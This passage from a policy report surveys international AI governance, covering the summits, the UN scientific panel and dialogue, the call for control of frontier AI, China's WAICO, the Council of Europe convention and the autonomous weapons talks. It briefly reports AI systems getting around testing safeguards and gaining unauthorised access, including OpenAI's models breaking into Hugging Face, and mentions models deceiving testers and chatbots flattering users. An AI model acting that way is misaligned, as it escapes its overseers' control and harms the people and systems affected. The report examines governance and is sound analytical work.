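| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control | To support a network of safety research |
| AI Seoul Summit (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign | "Severe risks" from help with weapons and from evading human oversight | To propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
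| AI Action Summit, Paris | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | None | To create a platform for AI in the public interest |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Signed | Signed | None | None beyond voluntary initiatives |

The United States and China both signed the declarations at two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither declaration required them to do anything specific. China did not sign the statement that came closest to setting limits. Four summits are too few to prove a rule, and the change of American president in January 2025 explains part of the pattern. But nothing in the record suggests that widely signed declarations lead to stricter ones.

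### What the declarations built, and what they may have replaced

Defenders of the summits say that the texts matter less than the cooperation around them. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an essay in the American law and policy journal Just Security, rejects the charge that such forums are talk shops. It concedes that dialogue cannot solve problems alone, but argues that governments need trusted channels to respond to harm together. It credits the summits with building the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition drew on over 100 experts from more than 30 countries.

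The contributors' own example shows the limits of this. In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, some of them minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal. The contributors conclude that governments need a faster way to act together, but if the summits had already built working channels, this was an easy case for using them. However, the safety institutes cannot order a company to stop publishing images, so the episode shows a gap in their powers more than a failure at testing.

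In Seoul, ministers turned the Bletchley declaration's vague worry about control into a usable description. Later declarations dropped that description, but the shared vocabulary has lasted better elsewhere. By November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A separate call from a summit under Macron, who had played down the risks in Paris, has the support of 17 states and 10 developers.

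There is little sign that governments were ready to accept something firmer and settled for declarations. Critics would need evidence of this to show that the declarations took the place of real commitments by letting leaders look active without giving anything up. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the major powers never had a reason to accept binding limits before a crisis. The United States builds most frontier models and could regulate them at home if it wished. Washington would not join a Chinese plan, and binding limits would require both powers to show outsiders how they train their best models. If Leicht is right, no firmer agreement was available for the declarations to replace.

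The Seoul thresholds are the best counterexample, since 27 governments had agreed on the subject and the deadline. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the agenda, and the next host may have other interests. This accounts for much of what happened to the thresholds. Leicht thinks Britain lost control of the subject once other governments began to care about AI, and that France then removed safety from the agenda.

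Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had chaired the leaders' session in Seoul. By the time the Paris summit opened, Sunak had lost an election, Yoon was suspended from office and Biden's term was over. Their successors had no legal obligation to follow a non-binding text, whereas a treaty in force would have bound them until they formally withdrew.

Leicht's argument has a difficulty too, because governments accepted the thresholds task without a crisis. The task was modest, but it was more than a theory of missing incentives would predict. The summit initiatives that have survived are mostly those that had a staff and a budget, such as the British institute and the scientific report. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, but no government there committed to that much.

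### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit, the Geneva AI Summit, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading the preparations. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million francs. It will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, so the summit will probably not produce a deal between Washington and Beijing.

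Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious the 2027 Geneva summit should be. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, wants to present Switzerland as a centre of research and thinks regulation should be minimal, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Members of all six groups in the lower house want the summit to concentrate on extreme risks and aim for verifiable results. One of them, the Green MP Gerhard Andrey, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* in November that the government now recommends accepting their motion. He wants an international basis for handling extreme risks, comparable to the rules for nuclear energy and large banks, and an independent Swiss laboratory to test models.

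Others are trying to shape the summit agenda from outside. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to arrive with a joint list of red lines for frontier AI. These countries would make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on consultations for the Swiss government, records requests for wider participation, particularly from the Global South. Wider participation may conflict with agreeing red lines, because the summits with the most participants produced the weakest texts on safety.

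Rösti has also said that Switzerland wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Such processes would address the weakness that caused the Seoul thresholds to fail, provided that someone other than the next host maintains them. The United Arab Emirates takes over as host in 2028.

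## The United Nations: a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and calls for an agency

Many governments consider the United Nations the natural home for AI rules because, unlike the summits, it has a permanent secretariat, and its 193 member states include almost every country. In August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. Neither can make binding rules. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore something stronger. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any global scheme to control AI.

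### How the UN came to have a panel and a dialogue

UN bodies took up AI long before the summits began. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, said on the podcast Global Dispatches that the first discussions date from 2013, when a UN human rights investigator raised the problem of weapons that select their own targets. That question went to separate arms control talks. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2021. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one led by China on helping poorer countries build their own expertise.

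The present institutions come mostly from the work of the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 and described a "global governance deficit" in which compliance often depends on goodwill. The experts counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the secretariat. They also considered an international agency with enforcement powers but did not recommend one, saying it might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

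Days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue, but replaced the fund with a request that the Secretary-General study voluntary ways of paying for training. Russia proposed amending the wider package that contained the Compact to say that the UN must not intervene in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

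Governments needed almost another year to agree how the panel and the dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution's limits help to explain the consensus. It covers only non-military AI and asks the panel for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue exists to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*), and it has no mandate to negotiate. Its co-chairs write a summary on their own authority, so governments do not have to approve the wording.

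### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

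The United States let the 2025 resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against the panel's list of members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. A scientific panel is the weakest of the four kinds of global body, and this one is not allowed to recommend policy, so the vote suggests that American objections to the UN go well beyond a fear of regulation.

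The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. They warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) highlight several findings behind this warning in their Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. It linked sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, to severe mental health harms. It also argued that poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops.

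The panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe. It also found that they are inconsistent and that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Companies themselves do many of the safety assessments of their models. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio says science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement does not include an estimate of how likely such harm is.

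The panel also described a difficulty that applies to its own work. Governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late for them to act. If a laboratory test shows that a model can deceive its testers, officials can reasonably reply that a contrived test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Serious harm in the real world would be clear evidence, but by then the model may be in use in many countries, or its weights may be public and impossible to recall.

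More research shortens this delay but cannot remove it. How much evidence is enough depends on how the harm of acting too early compares with the harm of acting too late, which is a political judgement that the panel's mandate excludes. Tanner and colleagues report that Bengio and Ressa also declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. This has probably helped the panel in Beijing, where a commentary from Fudan University praised the degree of scientific consensus and described the panel's task as recording agreement and disagreement to inform policy. But it also means that the panel has warned governments about delay without being able to tell them what to do first. Guterres, who is under no such restriction, told them at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

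An annual report is also slow for this subject. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is already slightly shorter than the panel's range, so each report may be well out of date before the next one appears. The panel can publish shorter thematic briefs between reports. According to Aguirre (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, the first brief came out on 21 September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The panel's full report is due in time for the second dialogue, in May 2027.

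### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and there were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Only 28 countries had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, so for many governments this was the first chance to speak about AI in a forum they could join without a host's invitation.

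More than 1,500 written submissions, received over six months of consultations before the meeting, showed a disagreement about priorities. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is partly because most UN members are developing countries with no frontier developer to regulate. Most governments at the UN would therefore probably not begin a negotiation with limits on frontier AI.

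Guterres asked governments for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, a session co-chair recalled in a United Nations transcript. He also proposed a child safety pledge and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The European Commission's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser sent by the United States, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wanted financing and measurable progress, according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.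 Among them were bans on social scoring, AI that decides to use lethal force and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" identified by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They found agreement that AI holds promise if governments weigh its risks, that wide gaps in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions frontier models, a threshold or a red line. They also commit nobody to an action, although two New York University researchers had urged the organisers in January to make the process "action-orientated" (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

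Experts whom Brookings convened later in July were more positive. Several thought the panel's report had extended the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and some saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is due to meet only once more, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair that session, which coincides with a high-level review of the Compact. Unless governments renew the dialogue then, the panel will have no meeting to report to. Guterres, who has pressed the issue for years, leaves office at the end of December.

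### The September call for an international institution

The most direct proposal for an agency came from outside these two bodies. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published its text on 21 September 2026, as the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches began. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, Støre had messaged Canada's Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that his government would join.

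*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain why some reports counted more countries. By November, 32 states had joined. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the start, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so the first signatories controlled well under a tenth of the world's top-end compute.

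The leaders justify the call by pointing to AI systems that have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They first demand that companies develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. But a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself, and the leaders do not promise to pass laws requiring one, though each could try to do so in their own country. They then ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise.

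The third demand is that UN members "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). As described, the institution would set standards and have some of the functions of an inspectorate, but it could not forbid a training run. Ministers left the idea of thresholds unfinished after Seoul, and this call does not give numbers for them either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text creates no agency and no mandatory testing regime. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the call, although supporters of a ban sometimes present it as a demand to restrain superintelligence.

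Two critics wanted faster action at home. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call but said every country should immediately license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt self-improving AI. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, told cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could use existing laws, including those against hacking, to punish the firms responsible. Both want governments to act at home first, which is compatible with pursuing a treaty. A government that already licenses its own developers would find it easier to carry out a treaty.

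### What the speakers in New York asked for

On 22 September Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to world leaders, and Presidents Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected these calls the same day. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the speed of progress was no reason to stop development or constrain it with new structures of global governance.

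Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council. All three asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had cooperated before on powerful new technologies. In May 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues had written that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deployed them. That authority would have been stronger than the body the leaders proposed three years later.

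A narrower proposal came on 13 October, when around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI with advanced hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents. The signatories wanted developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first. Bengio signed in his capacity as a scientist; he could not have made the recommendation as co-chair of the panel. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign, and argues that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. Containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, so the proposal would still make sense if he is right.

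Earlier appeals have had little success. In September 2025, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures support the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Less than four weeks remain before the deadline, and no such agreement exists.

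### How the UN could create something stronger

The General Assembly could vote to create a new AI body quite quickly, but its resolutions are only recommendations to states. Such a body could publish standards and collect reports, but it could visit a data centre only with the host government's permission. An agency with a right to inspect would need a treaty, as the IAEA did, and each state would have to accept the inspections. Thirty-two states could create one among themselves, but their inspectors would have no access to the American and Chinese sites that matter most.

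A Security Council resolution is probably the quickest way for the UN to produce a binding rule on frontier AI, because the council can impose obligations on every member at once, without ratification. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Amodei proposed to the council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would add little for most states, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop them by any means. A resolution modelled on 1540 that required states to make AI developers guard against such misuse would add more, and no permanent member would benefit from terrorists obtaining a virus. But it would cover only one of the dangers, and a White House opposed to global governance might still veto it.

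### China's proposed organisation

China is building a separate organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at the next conference, in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times reports partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which would match if China is the 29th signatory. WAICO's headquarters are tentatively planned for Shanghai.

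Chinese officials describe WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation and for narrowing the "intelligence gap" between countries. Their description includes no restrictions on developing frontier AI. The experts at Brookings noted that no Western countries and few African ones have signed, and some called the launch an exercise in optics with no clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

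The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit. Several experts worried that the two organisations together would encourage countries to think in terms of two blocs. So far the blocs are loose. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, then in September signed the Norwegian and Finnish call for a UN agency, which Washington opposes.

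### Why developing states want the UN in the lead, and Washington does not

At the UN, a country with no AI industry has a seat by right and the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, a writer on African development, argues for UN leadership in the Mail & Guardian article *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. Most African countries use frontier models that others build, yet they may suffer more than their share of the resulting fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. If the largest powers and companies write the rules, he argues, the rules will reproduce the inequalities that AI is supposed to reduce. He wants African governments to press for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, funding for regulators and a formal voice for countries without AI laboratories of their own.

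Developing states have also distrusted talk of safety. Dwan, who helped negotiate the Compact, recalls that some of them asked whether safety was a way to deny them access to a powerful technology, and feared a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else who joins. A compute ceiling would raise the same objection, since it would stop new countries from building what American and Chinese companies already have. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair in Geneva, told Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that developing countries worry AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up. Dwan thinks agreement on the need to manage risks has grown since the Compact negotiations, and the signatures of Kenya and South Africa on the September call support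 this. The call also promises not to widen the gap in access to AI, and the two countries probably would not have signed without that promise.

The United States has reasons for its position besides dislike of the UN. It holds about three quarters of the top-end compute, so rules on frontier AI would fall mainly on American companies, while most of the governments voting on them would have no such companies. Washington also fears that binding limits would weaken its firms while China advanced under its own rules, as Ohemeng-Boamah acknowledges. It can also point to the Geneva submissions, in which most governments cared more about obtaining AI than about controlling it. An agency that answered to them might spend its time on redistribution.

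These are reasons to avoid a regulator run by the General Assembly. They are weaker reasons to oppose an institution whose board gives the United States and China a decisive say, as in the later version of MIRI's draft, or a panel of scientists, which the United States voted against anyway. Still, American officials went to Geneva, and the United States had let the resolution that founded the dialogue pass without a vote. The experts at Brookings agreed that any forum would have a better chance if the United States took part. Before the September session, they had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to misuse of a model whose weights are public.

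## Two attempts at binding rules: the Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

Two sets of negotiations have aimed at binding international rules on AI. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and is separate from the European Union, completed a treaty in 2024. Since 2014, the parties to a UN convention on inhumane weapons have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they extended the talks by two years without committing to a treaty.

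### A treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law

In 2019 the Council of Europe asked a committee whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and spent two years negotiating the text, according to the Council of Europe. All 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). Russia had lost its membership in March 2022, after invading Ukraine, and China was not involved. Foreign ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The first ten signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU (Irish Tech News, *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*).

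The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law imposes general duties. Each party must ensure that AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must protect democratic institutions from AI that would undermine them, give people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and set requirements for transparency and oversight. It must also have a process for assessing and reducing risks, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Unlike the draft treaties described earlier, the convention leaves each government to judge for itself and focuses on how people use AI rather than how developers train it. Parties report to one another at a regular conference, but there are no international inspectors or penalties.

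The convention's rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same principles or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This choice probably made it easier for the United States to sign, since it has no general federal law on AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law.

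The convention does not limit frontier AI, mainly because it excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. This exclusion covers training even the most capable model, so no party has to cap the training or test the model before release. The exclusion does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but a government would usually learn of such a test only afterwards.

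These gaps also help explain why the negotiators succeeded. Most of the governments had already accepted the underlying human rights duties in other treaties, and the convention mostly asks them to apply those duties to AI. The EU had just agreed its own, much stricter AI Act. No government had to give up a weapon or a lead over a rival. The voting rules helped too. The Council's foreign ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no single member could veto the text. Countries outside the Council had no vote.

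Ratification has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament approved the step by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). In mid-2026 the EU was still the only party. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

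The EU's ratification commits its 27 member states but counts as only one of the five ratifications the convention needs. It does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU itself is not a member. None of the 27 has signed separately, so in practice those three will have to come from the other 19 Council members, 15 of which have signed. The convention enters into force at least three months after the last required ratification. If four more ratifications had arrived by December 2026, it would have entered into force by April 2027.

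The Council of Europe convention requires little, yet negotiators took roughly two and a half years to get from the start of drafting to the first signatures, and two years later it was still not in force. On the same timetable, a frontier AI treaty whose drafting began in January 2027 would open for signature in mid-2029, after the end-of-2028 cutoff for "soon".

### Weapons talks that any party can stop

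Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who launches it may not know what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Not all such weapons use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator chooses the targets. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and require armies to spare civilians as far as possible, but governments disagree about whether these weapons need additional rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

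The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties started discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

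This rule has shaped every decision since. In 2021 most parties wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The parties settled for ten more days of discussion in 2022. Fortune (2021) reported that an American representative called the vague outcome "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out. In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

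The parties also decide procedure by consensus, so one state can stop a meeting before substantive discussion begins. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted the role of observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024). After several episodes like this, the parties had trouble finding anyone willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

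Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, suspected that some states wanted the long mandate to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) contrasts the mandate with the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 states had just backed. The suspicion is plausible, since Russia calls discussion in other forums "counterproductive". But South Africa, which wants binding rules, also argued in September 2026 against moving the talks, because the CCW brings together states with different security interests.

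The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them on any scale, and the United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban. Those lasers could do little that other weapons could not, whereas autonomous drones could give an army a large advantage, which makes a ban on them much harder to accept.

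### What Russia and the United States took out

The expert group adopted its final report in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, each with about ten lawyers, according to Washington Post reporting retold in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

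The final version of the text no longer requires autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. It also drops a clause on ethical considerations and a provision that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also lacks references to the design and development of the weapons and to whether people can explain and trace what they do. It covers only the laws of war, while the draft covered all international law.

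Removing the word "predictable" matters most for the Red Cross's proposal, because a ban on unpredictable weapons needs an agreed standard of predictability. Removing the references to design and development also shifts the rules towards the moment of use, when it is harder to check what a weapon can do.

The group did agree on a description of what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us". It also agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the outcome "a monumental result". Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations and blamed changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Both assessments appear in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed definition is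 a real gain, since no treaty can work without one, but the duties attached to it are much weaker than most parties wanted.

At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and wanted each state to decide how humans would control them. India warned against stigmatising the technology. The United States wanted more years of expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice, arguing that questions such as when an army should review a modified weapon were still open. The delay that critics complain about therefore comes partly from disagreement over whether the technical work is finished.

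### Geneva, November 2026

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. American opposition at the UN has hardened since December 2024, when, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed a similar resolution.

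The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to letting the EU and civil society groups take part as observers, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. France tried to build support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

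The parties agreed early on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the parties replaced it with "elaborate", which some reports give as "develop". The experts now have until 2028 to produce an instrument by consensus, and they may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this "a significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Los Angeles Times that the parties were "pushing the can down the road" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

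The new mandate improves on 2021, when the parties agreed only to consider "possible measures". They have now agreed to write a text, but the mandate's wording postpones the main dispute, and in 2028 any one party will still be able to stop the text from becoming binding.

Russia received most of the blame. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. That account makes the American position look softer than it was. The United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but it would not commit to a binding treaty. Even if Russia had given way, the American objection would probably have been enough to block a binding treaty.

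The positions of other countries are less clear. The Guardian lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a new binding law. Yet Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that France and Germany joined 40 other states in September 2025 in calling the draft ready for negotiation. France said a year later that the new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate. The two countries may have wanted negotiations without insisting on a binding result. China supported a ban on using the weapons, but not on developing them, as early as 2021. The Guardian lists it among the states willing to accept a protocol, although it had abstained in October.

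### Would a different voting rule have helped?

If a conference is blocked, a majority of the CCW's parties can still call a conference on a new protocol under Article 8, and Panama suggested exploring this in September. The 70 parties that want negotiations would be enough. But that conference would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, as governments adopted the convention itself, so any objecting state could still block the protocol.

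They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that governments can agree on such treaties in 15 months, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty.

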